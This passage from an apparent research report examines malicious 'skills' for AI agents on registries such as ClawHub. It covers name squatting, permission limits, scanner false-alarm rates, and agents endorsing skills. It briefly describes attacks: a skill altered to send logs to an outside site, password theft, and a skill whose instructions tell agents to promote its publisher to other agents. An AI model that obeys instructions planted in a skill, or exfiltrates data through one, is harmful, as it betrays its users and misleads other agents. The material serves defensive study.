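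Signatures also depend on names that people can trust. In June 2026, Underhill's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* reported on skills whose names made them look official. They made up 23 of the 1,508 skills that the security firm Manifold examined, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*. None contained known malicious code, and ClawHub tightened its naming rules and removed the skills within days. But as of June, ClawHub had only proposed signing skills, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

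Restricted permissions are the only defence in the table that works even if nobody recognises that a skill is malicious. If the harness blocked internet access while an agent used the altered `incident-report`, the agent could not send the log to the outside website. Choosing the right limits is harder because publishers don't have to state what access a skill needs. A skill can also do harm without unusual access. For example, one of the five skills Unit 42 reported gave financial advice and steered users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission.

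The package manager pnpm, which installs JavaScript code, now hides the skills in a package from agents until the user runs `pnpm approve`, according to pnpm's *Agent Skills*. This prevents a skill from arriving unnoticed with other software. If the user withdraws approval, pnpm removes the link that let agents find the skill, which deals with the installed copy better than delisting does. However, one approval covers every skill in the package and every later version, so a skill that turned malicious in an update, like those in the July campaign, would need no new approval. Limiting each approval to one exact version would close that gap, but users would have to approve far more often and might stop reading what they approve.

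### How well scanners work

Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills, most of them generated for the benchmark, and 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that they presumed harmless. The most sensitive set-up, which used a language model, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the presumed harmless ones. VirusTotal flagged four of the presumed harmless skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones. Most scanners did worse when the harm was in a skill's instructions rather than its code.

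The false alarms matter more because malicious skills are rare. At about the rate Liu and colleagues found, a registry of 100,000 skills would contain 160 malicious ones. The most sensitive set-up would catch 157 of them but also flag about 23,400 harmless skills. Only one warning in 150 would be real, so users would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

The benchmark also makes VirusTotal's false-alarm rate look better than it is, because Guo and colleagues took their harmless skills from those that had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. VirusTotal did catch 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills in the benchmark, but two accounts had published 81% of these, and most delivered malware of a kind that antivirus programs readily recognize. VirusTotal's results on past campaigns are therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a new kind of attack.

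Scanners can be more selective than these results suggest. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, built a detector that traces how data moves between a skill's instructions, settings and scripts, because each file can look harmless on its own. It flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, and the researchers manually confirmed that 400 of these, nearly two in three, were malicious. Nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed. SKILLLITE, the detector by Ou and colleagues, uses small models that can run on a company's own computers. It had an F1 score of 0.905 on Guo and colleagues' benchmark, but 0.807 on a test built around the confirmed malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' study. Both misses and false alarms lower the F1 score.

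Scanners seldom flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Only 0.69% of the skills were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one. This isn't necessarily a fault, because one scanner looks for known malware, another for risky code, and the third for instructions that give an agent too much power. But a registry would lose many useful skills if it blocked everything any scanner flagged, and would miss most attacks if it blocked only what all three flagged.

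Checking whether a flagged skill fits the software project around it can remove many false alarms. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), by the maintainers of a library of research skills, describes a typical one. A skill reads the key for its own service and then contacts that service, which looks like theft to a scanner. When Holzbauer and colleagues did their study, ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills. The team checked 2,887 flagged cases from several sources against the surrounding projects, and only 15 still looked suspicious. The rest were not necessarily safe. The many forks in the campaign that began in July show that an attacker can copy a real project and put a malicious skill in it.

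### Whether agents can vouch for skills

Agents on Moltbook once spread a warning about a weather skill that stole passwords, which shows that agents can pass on useful information about skills. An endorsement such as "I used this and it was fine" is harder to trust than a warning, because other agents can check a specific accusation against the skill's file but can't check the endorsement that way.

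A skill may also influence the agent that endorses it. Guo and colleagues found a real skill with instructions for agents to spread its publisher's project to other agents. An agent that follows such instructions would recommend the skill without intending to deceive, and its good record would make the recommendation more persuasive.

A record of past endorsements alone is very weak evidence that an agent can spot malicious skills. If one skill in 630 is malicious, an agent that approves everything without looking has about an 85% chance of endorsing 100 skills without a mistake. To be informative, a reputation score must include results from tests with malicious skills planted among harmless ones. It must also count false alarms, because otherwise an agent could earn a perfect score by rejecting everything.

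An identity system would have to show who is responsible for each agent, as well as confirm that the same account is speaking. People who owned agents on Moltbook at one point had an average of 88 each, so 88 endorsements could come from one person. Even agents with different owners don't provide independent checks if they all rely on the same scanner.

A useful endorsement might look like this invented example:

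```
skill: incident-report, exact revision 7c41e9
checked by: Agent C, operated by Example Ltd
method: 12 past outages, in a sandbox with fake passwords
result: no undeclared connections
date: 2026-11-30
signed: Example Ltd
```

Another company could repeat the tests, confirm that it has the same revision, and complain to Example Ltd if the result is wrong. The record would not rule out code that stays dormant for 12 runs, and it would no longer apply once someone edited the skill. Such records could already be useful inside one company, which knows who runs each agent and can withdraw a bad skill from all of them. An endorsement from a stranger's agent is at most a reason to test the skill in a sandbox.
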